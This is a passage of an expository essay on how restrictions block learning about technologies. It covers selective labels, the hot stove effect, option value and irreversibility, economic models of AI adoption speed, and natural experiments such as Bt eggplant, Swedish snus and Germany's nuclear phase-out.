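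A change to the regulator's example shows how this happens. Suppose that one period of use is no longer enough to tell whether the activity is good or bad. Each period brings either a gain of 2 or a loss of 3. A good activity brings the gain 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so the averages are still +1 and −2. The regulator again has eleven periods, and the activity is worth trying.

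If the first period brings a loss, the chance that the activity is good falls from 60% to 27% by Bayes' rule. Trying it again would have an expected value of about −0.1, even allowing for everything she might learn in the remaining ten periods. She therefore bans it permanently, which is the right decision given what she knows. But a good activity has a 20% chance of starting with a loss, and society then loses something useful because of one unlucky period. If she had more periods ahead, she would tolerate more early losses, though a long enough run of them would still persuade her to stop, provided that she valued the future less than the present.

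Sellers do worse if they always choose the price that looks most profitable for the next sale. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible patterns of demand. At a price of 1, each customer has a 50% chance of buying under either pattern, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which pattern is true. A short-sighted seller may drift towards a price like this and stay there.

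A ban that everybody obeys is just as uninformative. Harrison and colleagues also found that a seller who always avoids the uninformative price learns the truth very quickly, and that modest changes to the short-sighted policy worked almost as well as could be hoped. A regulator may likewise not need an ideal programme of experiments, as long as she permits enough use to tell the two possibilities apart.

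### Rules that outlast their purpose

In these examples the activity is permanently good or bad, but real dangers change, as they did when aircraft became quieter. Warren and Wilkening (2010), in *Regulatory Fog*, model a rule that may be necessary when a regulator imposes it and unnecessary later, but the rule itself prevents her from noticing the change.

In the model, a factory will pollute only if conditions make pollution profitable, and those conditions change from time to time. Pollution costs society 1 per period, and a rule that prevents it costs a smaller amount, d. The regulator can learn the conditions by seeing whether the factory pollutes, but only without the rule, because the rule keeps the factory clean under all conditions.

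In their illustrations, Warren and Wilkening assume that conditions have a 5% chance of changing in each period and that the regulator values each period at 90% of the one before. If she could always see the conditions, she would keep the rule permanently only if d were 0.05 or less. When the rule hides them, their formula raises that limit to about 0.16, or to 0.5 if she cares only about the present period. A rule whose burden is a tenth of the harm it prevents would therefore last 20 periods on average if she could see the conditions, but would be permanent if it hid them.

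While a rule is in force, a regulator can only guess whether it is still needed. Her estimate of the chance that it is needed falls slowly from 95% towards 50% but never goes lower, although the danger may have gone. When a rule is very expensive, the missing information instead leads her to lift it repeatedly to check, and she often finds that the danger is still there.

Warren and Wilkening's main historical example is the American airline industry. From 1938 until deregulation in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares, routes and the entry of new airlines, but it had no power over flights within a single state. Researchers found that flights between San Francisco and Los Angeles cost less than half as much as flights between Boston and Washington, a similar distance, and were not visibly more dangerous or prone to delay. A Senate subcommittee spent a day on the comparison in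 1975. Warren and Wilkening consider these studies a major cause of deregulation.

They admit that direct evidence of rules surviving for lack of information is hard to find. A common rival explanation is that rules survive because the firms they protect lobby for them. The airline case does not rule out this explanation, since the studies may have mattered by giving reformers evidence to use against the lobbyists. Both explanations can be true, and lobbying is easier when nobody can show what a rule costs.

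### Refused loans and denied bail

One-sided feedback also arises in decisions about individual people, where researchers have studied it closely. A bank sees whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If it wrongly believes that people without a permanent address are bad risks, it will refuse them all, and its records will contain nothing to correct the belief.

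Courts have the same difficulty with bail. A judge who releases a defendant before trial will find out whether the defendant returns to court. If the judge detains the defendant, "we are blind to the counterfactual", as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) puts it. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. The problem makes it hard to tell whether a computer program could make better decisions than judges, because the program may recommend releasing people whom judges detained, and no outcomes exist for those people. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

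More records of the same kind don't help, because the same decision-makers select them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

Comparing judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released, then the lenient judge released 30 more defendants and had 12 more failures. The defendants whom only the strict judge would detain therefore have a failure rate of about 40%, compared with 10% for those both would release.

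This method can't show how many of the last ten defendants, whom even the lenient judge detained, would have failed if released. If the court released everybody, the number of failures could be from 18 to 28. The method also requires that defendants be assigned to judges at random, and that the strict judge release only people whom the lenient judge would also release. If the two judges worry about different things, the calculation is wrong.

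When some governments permit a technology and others ban it, their outcomes can be compared in a similar way, but nobody assigns technologies to governments at random. If every government bans the technology, they are all like the strictest judge, and there are no outcomes anywhere from permitting it.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes another approach, which is to fill in missing outcomes with the experts' own judgment in cases where they consistently agree. That may be reasonable for doctors or judges who have seen how similar cases turned out. But it is a poor way to check a universal ban, because the experts' agreement is what needs checking.

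The surest remedy is to accept a few cases that would normally be refused. Campbell suggested a fair way to do this when officials award something by score, such as a scholarship. They treat candidates close to the pass mark as tied and choose among them by lottery. A bank could do the same with applicants just below its usual limit. It would lose some money on those who did not repay, but it would learn whether the limit was in the right place. It would still know nothing about applicants far below the limit.

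### The hot stove effect

People who start with an open mind can also lose the evidence, if they have one bad experience and never try again. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that once a cat sits on a hot stove lid, it will not sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

The effect makes some errors last much longer than others. In the example with gains of 2 and losses of 3, a good activity has a 20% chance of looking bad in its first period, and a bad activity has the same chance of looking good. If a good activity starts with a loss, the regulator bans it and never sees the gains that would have changed her mind. She continues to permit a bad activity that starts with a gain, so she sees its later losses. She has a 64% chance of seeing two losses in a row and banning it within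 two more periods, and a 96% chance of banning it within eight.

After some years, a society that responds sensibly to experience will therefore have more false alarms than false reassurances among its settled beliefs. This is a reason to re-examine old bans that rest on a few early failures, perhaps including the American ban on supersonic flight.

But a mistaken belief that a technology is safe gets corrected only if people are harmed and notice the harm. By the time people link a slow disease to a product, a large industry may depend on the product and dispute the evidence, so the mistaken belief can also last a long time. Trial and error corrects such mistakes best when harm appears quickly and has an obvious cause, as with a crash or an explosion.

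Having several independent decision-makers can reduce the chance that a false alarm ends a good activity everywhere. If a good activity has a 20% chance of beginning with a loss and five countries try it independently, the chance that all five begin with a loss is one in 3,125. If four of them instead wait for the first country's result and copy its decision, the chance that all five give the activity up after one period is 20%. But if the activity is bad, independent trials expose five populations to the first period of harm instead of one.

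### When a trial is worth its cost

All these calculations depend on a trial being informative. In the regulator's first example, one period showed whether the activity was good or bad, and the trial was worth 5.8. When gains and losses depended partly on luck, the best she could expect over the same eleven periods was about 3.9. If a good and a bad activity look identical during the trial, she loses the 0.2 and learns nothing. This is roughly what happens when the danger is a once-a-century catastrophe.

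A trial can also produce plenty of data and still mislead, because its results may depend on restrictions elsewhere. When eight central and eastern European countries joined the European Union in 2004, only Britain, Ireland and Sweden immediately opened their labour markets to workers from them. Forecasts had put migration from these countries to Britain at 5,000 to 17,000 people a year. Warren and Wilkening report that 52,000 came in 2004 and 92,000 in 2006. The numbers may have exceeded the forecasts partly because most other members kept their restrictions, so people who might have gone elsewhere went to Britain. If so, the British figures overstated how many would have come to Britain if every country had opened at once.

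The harm from a trial must also have a limit. In the examples, the regulator could lose at most 2 or 3 in one period, and she could always stop. Wildavsky's example of the steam engine also meets this condition. Boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, but each one was local, and engineers could examine the wreckage and build a stronger boiler. If the first failure does permanent damage, the regulator cannot count on stopping in time, and the same figures may favour the ban. The calculation also combines everyone's gains and losses. The people under a flight path may suffer most of the harm from a trial that benefits passengers and airlines, so an expected value of 5.8 does not by itself make the trial fair to them.

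Finally, someone who can change the rule has to learn from the result and act on it. The gain of 5.8 comes entirely from what happens after the trial, so if the regulator bans the activity whatever she finds, the trial is worth −0.2. Officials who expect to leave office soon have little reason to accept a visible failure now for a benefit that will arrive under their successors. Warren and Wilkening cite some evidence that American states whose legislators serve longer terms have been more likely to remove professional licensing rules, which supports this point.

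## The argument from reversibility

A trial is low-risk only if someone can end it and ending it also stops the damage. Many people who favour restricting a risky technology therefore argue that a government can lift a ban, but nobody can undo a release. If they are right, anyone who is unsure should restrict first, because a mistaken restriction can be corrected later. But whether a ban can be lifted and whether a release can be undone both depend on the technology.

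### Recalling a release and lifting a ban

Some technologies are easy to withdraw after release. If the FAA had let airliners fly supersonically over land in the 1980s and residents had hated the noise, the agency could have ended it by stopping the flights. A regulator can also withdraw a medicine, though patients already injured by the drug may not recover. But nobody can withdraw an escaped virus, a published recipe for a nerve agent, or an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

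Other technologies become hard to withdraw because people come to depend on them. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether the effects would fade if people stopped causing them and whether people could deliberately undo them.

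The claim that bans are reversible also needs qualifying. A parliament can repeal a law quickly, but it cannot restore what people lost while the law was in force, such as the lives of those who died because a useful medicine was illegal. Defenders of the claim usually mean that society can still adopt the technology next year, losing only one year's benefits. That is often true, but some technologies are worth much less if they are adopted late, as a vaccine is after an epidemic.

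### When the first mistake is permanent

In the regulator's first example, the activity had a 60% chance of bringing 1 a period for eleven periods. Trying it was worth 5.8, because she could ban it after one bad period. Now suppose that a bad activity instead causes a single loss, L, that nobody can undo. The trial is worth

0.6 × (1 + 10) − 0.4 × L = 6.6 − 0.4L

which is positive only if L is below 16.5. If the loss is larger than that, she should not run the trial, even though the activity is probably good.

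The harm does not have to be large in any one period to pass this limit. If a bad activity does harm of only 2 per period but nobody can stop it, the harm totals 22 over the eleven periods, and the expected value of the trial is −2.2.

Someone who objects that a release is irreversible has given a reason for caution, but still has to say how large the loss might be and how likely it is. The limit would be 99 if the chance that the activity is good were 90%, and 76.5 if that chance were still 60% but fifty periods followed the trial.

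The regulator may also be able to study the activity without permitting it. If one period of free laboratory research would reveal the answer, she would lose a period of use but avoid the harm, and the research would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, slightly more than the original trial. If the research took four periods, it would be worth only 4.2, and the original trial would be better. But if the activity might cause an irreversible loss of 10, a trial would be worth only 2.6, and research would be better even if it took six periods, provided it could answer the question.

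### Option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, when they were thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of wild areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. People can still build on a forest they have left alone, but they cannot restore an old forest they have cut down. Leaving it alone therefore has an option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. (Economists often call this particular kind "quasi-option value", because the shorter name already had another use.)

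A numerical example, based on the two-period model in Fisher and Hanemann (1985), *Quasi-Option Value*, shows where this value comes from. Developing a valley now would bring a gain of 1 this period. Next period, the developed valley has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12, the loss if the undeveloped valley turns out to have been precious. Its average worth next period is therefore 1.2.

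A planner who works only with averages will develop the valley now and expect 2.2, since waiting seems worth only 1.2. But suppose biologists will know by the next period whether the valley is precious. If she waits, she can use their finding and develop the valley only if it is not precious, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The option value is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

She should still develop the valley now if doing so would bring more than 4.8 this period. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people should then weigh against the costs in the usual way. In Graham-Tomasi's more general treatment, *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), the information must also be able to change the decision. Waiting has no option value if every possible finding would favour development, or if every one would count against it.

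### When waiting teaches nothing

In the valley example, the biologists get their findings whether or not anybody builds. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and the economist A. Myrick Freeman separately objected that sometimes only development provides the information. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, where somebody has to drill to learn how much there is.

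If the planner could learn the valley's value only by developing it, waiting would lose its option value and again be worth 1.2. The planner should then develop it now, for an expected 2.2. Charlier reaches a similar conclusion about genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. If we can learn what they do only by releasing them irreversibly, the usual reason for holding back may disappear.

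Fisher and Hanemann accepted this logic but thought its importance depended on two things, the first being whether the information comes only from development. They doubted that it usually does, because the main uncertainty tends to be about the environment, which scientists can study without building anything. They considered oil prospecting an unusual case.

The second was how much development it takes. Suppose that building on a tenth of the valley is enough to show whether the whole valley is precious. The planner gains 0.1 now. She develops the rest only if the news is good, so the plan is worth

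0.1 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.62

This plan is far better than developing everything at once, and almost as good as learning without building. If she had to build on half the valley to find out, the plan would be worth 4.1. The need to learn from use is therefore a good argument for some use, but seldom for unlimited use. The argument fails altogether when even the smallest informative trial could do the full damage, as when a laboratory releases a contagious virus to see whether it spreads.

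### Collingridge's dilemma

With technologies, timing is also a difficulty, as the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

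*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024; final version published 2025) describes the same problem for AI. By the time the harms of one design emerge, developers may have taken it so far that switching to a safer design is difficult or impossible. Gans compares this with nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and later builders kept to it. He proposes funding research on several designs, including those losing in the market, so that regulators have something to switch to.

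An early ban keeps a technology easy to control because no industry grows up around it, but people learn no more about its effects unless they can learn from something other than its use. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A ban may be easy to reverse at first, but it can become entrenched too.

### How a ban becomes hard to lift

A long ban can destroy the ability to do what it forbids. Engineers retire, suppliers close, and students train for other work. Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, so lifting the American ban will not by itself put any passengers on a supersonic flight. The ban may not be the main reason Concorde has no successor, since the plane was expensive to run even where it was legal. Even the prospect of tighter law can reduce invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting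 of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Inventors can therefore leave a field quickly, but the finding doesn't show how long they take to return.

Some people also benefit from a ban and will defend it, including companies that sell the permitted alternative and officials whose job is to enforce the ban. Established airlines, for example, benefited from the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over new entrants. An entrenched technology has defenders too, but they are usually easier to oppose because critics can point to the harm it does. The companies and customers who would have benefited from a banned technology may not know it.

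The third obstacle is the lack of evidence. A legislator who proposes repeal has to say what will happen afterwards, and a well-enforced ban leaves little evidence for predicting that. If she is wrong, voters will blame her for visible harm, whereas nobody will blame her for leaving the ban in place. The supersonic ban has lasted more than fifty years, while American alcohol prohibition lasted only thirteen, perhaps partly because so many people broke it that everyone could see the harm it did.

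Obstacles to lifting a ban are a reason to permit more at the start. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, considered investments that people might later be unable to change. They should start with a smaller investment if they may be unable to reduce it later, and a larger one if they may be unable to increase it. If they face both risks, the best starting investment could be either larger or smaller.

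A sufficiently determined majority can still end a ban, even if lobbyists, a lack of engineers and nervous legislators can delay this for decades, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. The claim that bans are reversible and releases are not is therefore sound for the worst dangers, but much weaker for a technology that people could withdraw with some effort.

### A model of learning by waiting

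Economists have recently built option value into models of AI, but they disagree about how people would learn of its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting, in which information arrives with time even if nobody uses the technology more. In their model, a new technology that grows more productive each year can replace an old one in every sector of the economy. It may also lead to a disaster, after which some sectors could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely.

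They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what each sector produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

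In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can favour slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. It also makes the distant future matter more, so a few years of delay matter less. When possible damages are small compared with output, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

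Adoption also starts slowly because the new technology in the example begins no better than the old one, so there is almost nothing to gain from switching at first. With the lower growth rate, the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. During that time the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody has used the technology.

That fall is justified only if a disaster would have become apparent even if no one used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. If they are wrong, 18 years without a disaster are as little evidence of safety as the same years under an effective ban. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

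### A model of learning by doing

Gans assumes the opposite, that information comes only from using or scaling up the technology (learning by doing). His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses she permits, so she learns nothing if she permits none.

A regulator who can later withdraw a technology should permit it fully in the first period whenever she thinks it is worthwhile on average, and sometimes even when she thinks it is not. What she learns improves her second decision, and delay only postpones that learning. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

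If she cannot withdraw it, partial use may be best. Take gains of 1 and losses of 2 again, with a 65% chance that the activity is good. Permitting it everywhere for both periods has an expected value of −0.1, and never permitting it is worth 0. Suppose instead that she permits it in half the country, which gives her an even chance of discovering any harm, and extends it to the other half only if she sees none. A good activity then brings 0.5 in the first period and 1 in the second. A bad one loses 1 in the first period and, on average, 1.5 in the second. The plan is worth

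0.65 × 1.5 − 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.1

Gans also compares this kind of learning with "lab learning," in which tests reveal harm without public use. The table gives his results for how the prospect of learning should change first-period use.

| | People can withdraw the technology | People cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Only use reveals harm** | Permit more | Permit less if the technology seems worthwhile on average, and possibly more if it does not |
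| **Laboratory tests reveal harm** | No change | Permit less if the technology seems worthwhile on average, otherwise no change |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The two models do not contradict each other, since each follows from its own assumptions. Which one applies depends on the particular danger. Gans thinks laboratory tests work worst when a technology changes people's behaviour. A test might show that AI makes school assessment harder, for example, but miss the new ways of learning that develop later.

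Some regulation is designed to use both sources. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. After a sandbox trial, the regulator would decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This works well if the sandbox resembles ordinary use and nothing dangerous escapes from it.

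### A speed limit

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, people learn about a technology only by scaling it up. Their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds learning by waiting. In this model, a technology's level rises as a firm develops or deploys it, and people can learn both from a higher level and from the passage of time. Learning some facts requires both. For example, a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used a product for enough years.

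Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology is either good or bad for society, and that nobody knows which at the start. The firm that controls it may know more than the regulator. The firm is also more willing to gamble, because it suffers less of the harm or keeps more of the gain. They assume that the level of the technology can never fall, so raising it too quickly may do permanent damage, while raising it too slowly delays the benefits.

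The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far she would take the technology if she controlled it herself, given everything she knows, and sets that level as the maximum. The firm may go up to the maximum untaxed but not beyond it. The next maximum can rise after good news or stay the same after bad news.

Their first theorem shows that society can expect to do at least as well under the speed limit as if the regulator had steered the technology herself, whatever the firm knows or later learns and however much it likes to gamble. No other system of taxes and limits can guarantee more. This is because the limit stops the firm from going too fast, and if a firm that likes to gamble goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, so society benefits from its caution.

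The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to her rule. She might announce a strict rule and later prefer another, and a firm that expected this might stall or rush to influence her. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if she never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee, provided the technology has finitely many possible levels.

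Neither theorem shows that any real technology is moving too fast. The best limit could be zero, or so high that it never affects the firm. To set it, the regulator needs estimates of the benefits and harms at each level, but a restriction often keeps the regulator from getting the evidence for those estimates. A rule with the best worst case may also do worse than another rule in the most likely cases. The model contains one firm, so it leaves out competitors abroad who ignore the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set limits and how to enforce them.

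Another assumption of the model is irreversibility, meaning that the level cannot fall. If people could lower it after bad news, as Gans allows in his reversible case, they would have less reason to go slowly. Because they cannot, a regulator who gets bad news can only prevent further growth, so each step has to be small enough for society to live with permanently. This approach suits a technology that spreads gradually, such as driverless cars licensed city by city, better than an open-weight AI model, which a single release can put within everyone's reach.

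Slowing the adoption of a technology can make sense even if nobody learns anything from the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slower growth gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by writing laws or developing vaccines. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy with a limited capacity to adjust to AI. In the model, if the gain from AI is below a certain threshold, at least one slower rate of adoption is better than adopting it everywhere at once. Unlike the argument from learning, this one depends on people using the extra time to adapt rather than on what they learn during it.

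### The precautionary principle

Reversibility also matters to the precautionary principle, which many governments have written into environmental law. Under its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under stronger versions, people should not go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they know it is safe. Writing about AI in Business & Finance, Gans described the principle as a call to slow down and learn more, and he preferred to learn from small-scale experiments.

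The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precautions. As Wildavsky had said of nuclear power, the alternatives to a rejected technology have their own dangers, and nobody can prove them safe. If uncertainty about serious harm is enough to rule out an action, it rules out both building a reactor and banning one. In practice, people escape the contradiction by noticing only one of the dangers, usually that of the new technology.

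This objection does not apply to the Rio version, which only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. That narrowness also limits its guidance, because it does not identify which measures are worth taking.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle course in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain above that outcome, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. These conditions answer Sunstein's objection when the dangers on the two sides are very unequal. A proposal to release a contagious engineered virus out of curiosity easily meets them, but a new antibiotic does not, because patients may die whether or not doctors can use it.

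## Comparing places and periods with and without a restriction

A government that bans a product cannot observe how its own people would have used it, but it may be able to look at a similar country that permits the product. Each country's results can then indicate what would have happened in the other under the opposite policy. Data from the same country before the ban or after a repeal can serve the same purpose.

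Suppose that a country bans a product, and that deaths from a disease linked to it then fall from 60 to 45 per 100,000 people. In a neighbouring country that still sells the product, deaths fall from 50 to 44 over the same years. If researchers compare the first country with its own past, the ban seems to have prevented 15 deaths per 100,000. If they compare the two countries after the ban, it seems to have done nothing, because the country with the ban still has slightly more deaths. Economists usually subtract one change from the other:

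(60 − 45) − (50 − 44) = 9

This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between the countries, such as an older population in one, and of trends they share, such as improving hospitals. It gives the right answer only if deaths in the first country would also have fallen by 6 without the ban. Researchers can check whether deaths in the two countries moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have kept doing so without the ban.

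That assumption is most plausible when the rules differ for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which makes the comparison a natural experiment. The random assignment of defendants to judges is one example, but governments rarely choose at random where to impose a restriction. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year might have been better anyway, so even a comparison with neighbouring states could make the crackdown look more effective than it was.

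### Insect-resistant eggplant

India and Bangladesh made opposite decisions about Bt eggplant, which carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that protects it against the fruit and shoot borer, the region's worst eggplant pest. In 2010 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, halted its commercial release, overruling his ministry's scientific body, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours crop biotechnology. Bangladesh approved four varieties in 2013.

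Researchers could therefore run an experiment in Bangladesh on a crop that Indian farmers could not legally grow. *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, which took place in four northwestern districts. A survey firm randomly assigned 100 villages to Bt eggplant and 100 to a conventional variety, and picked six farmers in each village. From November 2017 every farmer grew a plot of about 0.04 hectares. Both groups received seedlings, the same fertilizer and regular visits from agricultural officers.

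At the end of the season, farmers reported borer damage on 1.8% of the Bt plants and 33.9% of the conventional ones. The conventional growers sprayed pesticide about 21 times, and the Bt growers sprayed about 7 fewer times. Bt plots yielded an average of 13,914 kg of usable fruit per hectare, against 10,483 kg for conventional plots. People in the Bt households who worked in the fields were 6 percentage points less likely to report symptoms that pesticides can cause, such as dizziness and skin disease.

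The headline figures in the 2019 version are a 42% rise in yields and a 47% fall in pesticide costs. In the published version, Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021), in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, they are 51% and 37.5%. The farmers' results hardly changed between the two, but the 2019 version reported differences in logarithms as if they were percentages. Converting them properly gives about 52% and 37.5%. Simply comparing the average farmer in each group gives a change of about a third in both yields and costs.

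Random assignment matters because the farmers who choose a new crop may be better farmers to begin with. *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh* describes an earlier survey of 855 farmers in which Bt growers earned six times as much per hectare as other growers. *Impact of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers' income and production* matched Bt growers in one district with similar farmers who grew ordinary eggplant, and found yield gains of roughly 5,300 to 5,900 kg per hectare. The randomized trial found a gain of about 3,600 kg per hectare. Different districts and seasons may explain part of the gap, but another obvious possible cause is that better farmers chose to grow Bt eggplant.

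The trial has weaknesses of its own. The farmers knew which crop they were growing and reported their own symptoms, and the trial found no clear reduction in working days lost to illness. It compared Bt eggplant with one conventional variety, which some farmers might not have chosen. It also lasted one season, whereas borers may take many seasons to evolve resistance to the Bt gene. If resistant borers spread, much of the gain will disappear. To slow resistance, farmers are supposed to plant a border of ordinary eggplant around the crop. The researchers checked that the trial's farmers had done so, but *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh* (Haque and Saha, 2020) found that only 52% of the 101 growers interviewed kept up the borders.

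Whether the results apply to India depends on how similar the two countries' pests, farmers and markets are. It seems reasonable to assume that the results for yields and pesticides do apply. The trial is less useful for judging some of the objections Indians raised. According to PMF IAS, an Indian exam-preparation site, a committee appointed by the Supreme Court recommended in 2013 that India ban the release of any modified crop that originated there or has its greatest genetic variety there. Eggplant probably qualifies. The fear is that modified genes will spread into wild relatives and local varieties, and one season's harvest cannot show whether they will.

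### Snus in Sweden

Snus is moist tobacco that users hold under the lip. The European Union banned its sale in 1992, and Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined in 1995.

Swedish men die of tobacco much less often than other European men. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Swedish men can thank snus for health* reports 222 tobacco deaths per 100,000 among men aged 60 to 69, against a median of 550 in the other EU member states. In 2004–05, only 13% of Swedish men aged 35 to 44 smoked, while 31% used snus.

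Some opponents of the ban have blamed it for the whole gap. R Street Institute's *EU snus ban costs more lives* repeats an estimate that 355,000 men's lives a year could be saved if the rest of the EU matched Sweden's rate of tobacco deaths. The ban would be responsible for all of those deaths only if snus explained Sweden's whole advantage and other Europeans would have taken it up as readily as Swedes, and neither is likely. Swedes were already using snus more than other Europeans long before the ban, which is why their government wanted the exemption.

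The EU's scientific committee concluded that nobody could extrapolate Swedish trends to countries where snus was unavailable. The American researcher Brad Rodu, who has long promoted snus as a substitute for smoking, quoted this on his blog, Rodu Tobacco Truth (2009), and conceded that nobody could predict how much snus would reduce smoking elsewhere. He and the epidemiologist Phil Cole instead calculated that the other countries would avoid 274,000 deaths a year if their men smoked as little as Swedish men. This is a good measure of how much harm smoking does, but it doesn't show how many smokers would have switched to snus.

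Swedish women are a better comparison group for Swedish men. They have the same hospitals and tobacco taxes but seldom use snus, and they have no comparable advantage over women elsewhere in Europe. Between 1976 and 2002, daily smoking fell from 40% to 15% among Swedish men and from 34% to 20% among women. If, without snus, smoking would have fallen by as many percentage points among men as it did among women, snus accounts for 11 points of the men's 25-point decline. But men and women took up smoking at different times and may have responded differently to prices and warnings, so this figure is also rough.

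The choice of comparison can change the estimate tenfold. If snus users would otherwise have smoked, snus prevented some 8,000 or 9,000 lung cancer deaths in Sweden from 1980 to 2009. Comparing Sweden's death rates with those of other countries gives nearly 78,000, because that method also counts the effects of everything else that makes Swedes healthier. The smaller figure is more believable, though it still depends on guessing what snus users would have done without snus. The Swedish data are strong evidence that smokers who switch to snus are much safer, but they don't show how many smokers in France or Poland would have switched if snus had been allowed there, or how many non-smokers would have started using it.

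### Nuclear power in Germany

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and planned to close the rest by 2022. The timing was useful to researchers because the earthquake that led to the accident had nothing to do with coal use or air quality in Germany. But no other country had a power system similar enough to show how Germany's would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

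Germany without its nuclear phase-out can't be observed, so Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records of power plant operations and machine learning to estimate how the power system would have run without the closures. They then compared that estimate with what happened. Coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They estimated that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

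These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million for each death, and a different value would change the total. The journal version of the study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), replaced the earlier estimate with a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The phase-out's actual effects were the same, so the difference between the versions gives an idea of how much the estimate depends on the modelling.

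Some parts of the calculation are easier to trust than others. A model of hourly plant operations can be tested on hours that its builders left out, and it is clear even without a model that coal plants would run more when reactors close. It is harder to know how many people die from a given amount of extra pollution, and harder still to know what energy companies would have built over the following decade if the reactors had stayed open. They might have closed coal plants sooner, in which case the phase-out did more harm than the model estimates, or they might have built fewer wind farms.

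The benefit of the phase-out is even harder to see than its cost, because it consists mainly of accidents that did not happen. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. Avoiding it would be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the closed reactors would together have had such an accident about once every 60 to 170 years. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would think the phase-out worthwhile only if they greatly overestimated the danger. They may well be right, but they have to take the accident risk from engineering studies and the record of reactors elsewhere, because a few years without an accident in Germany are almost no evidence of how likely one was.

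### Counting drinks during Prohibition

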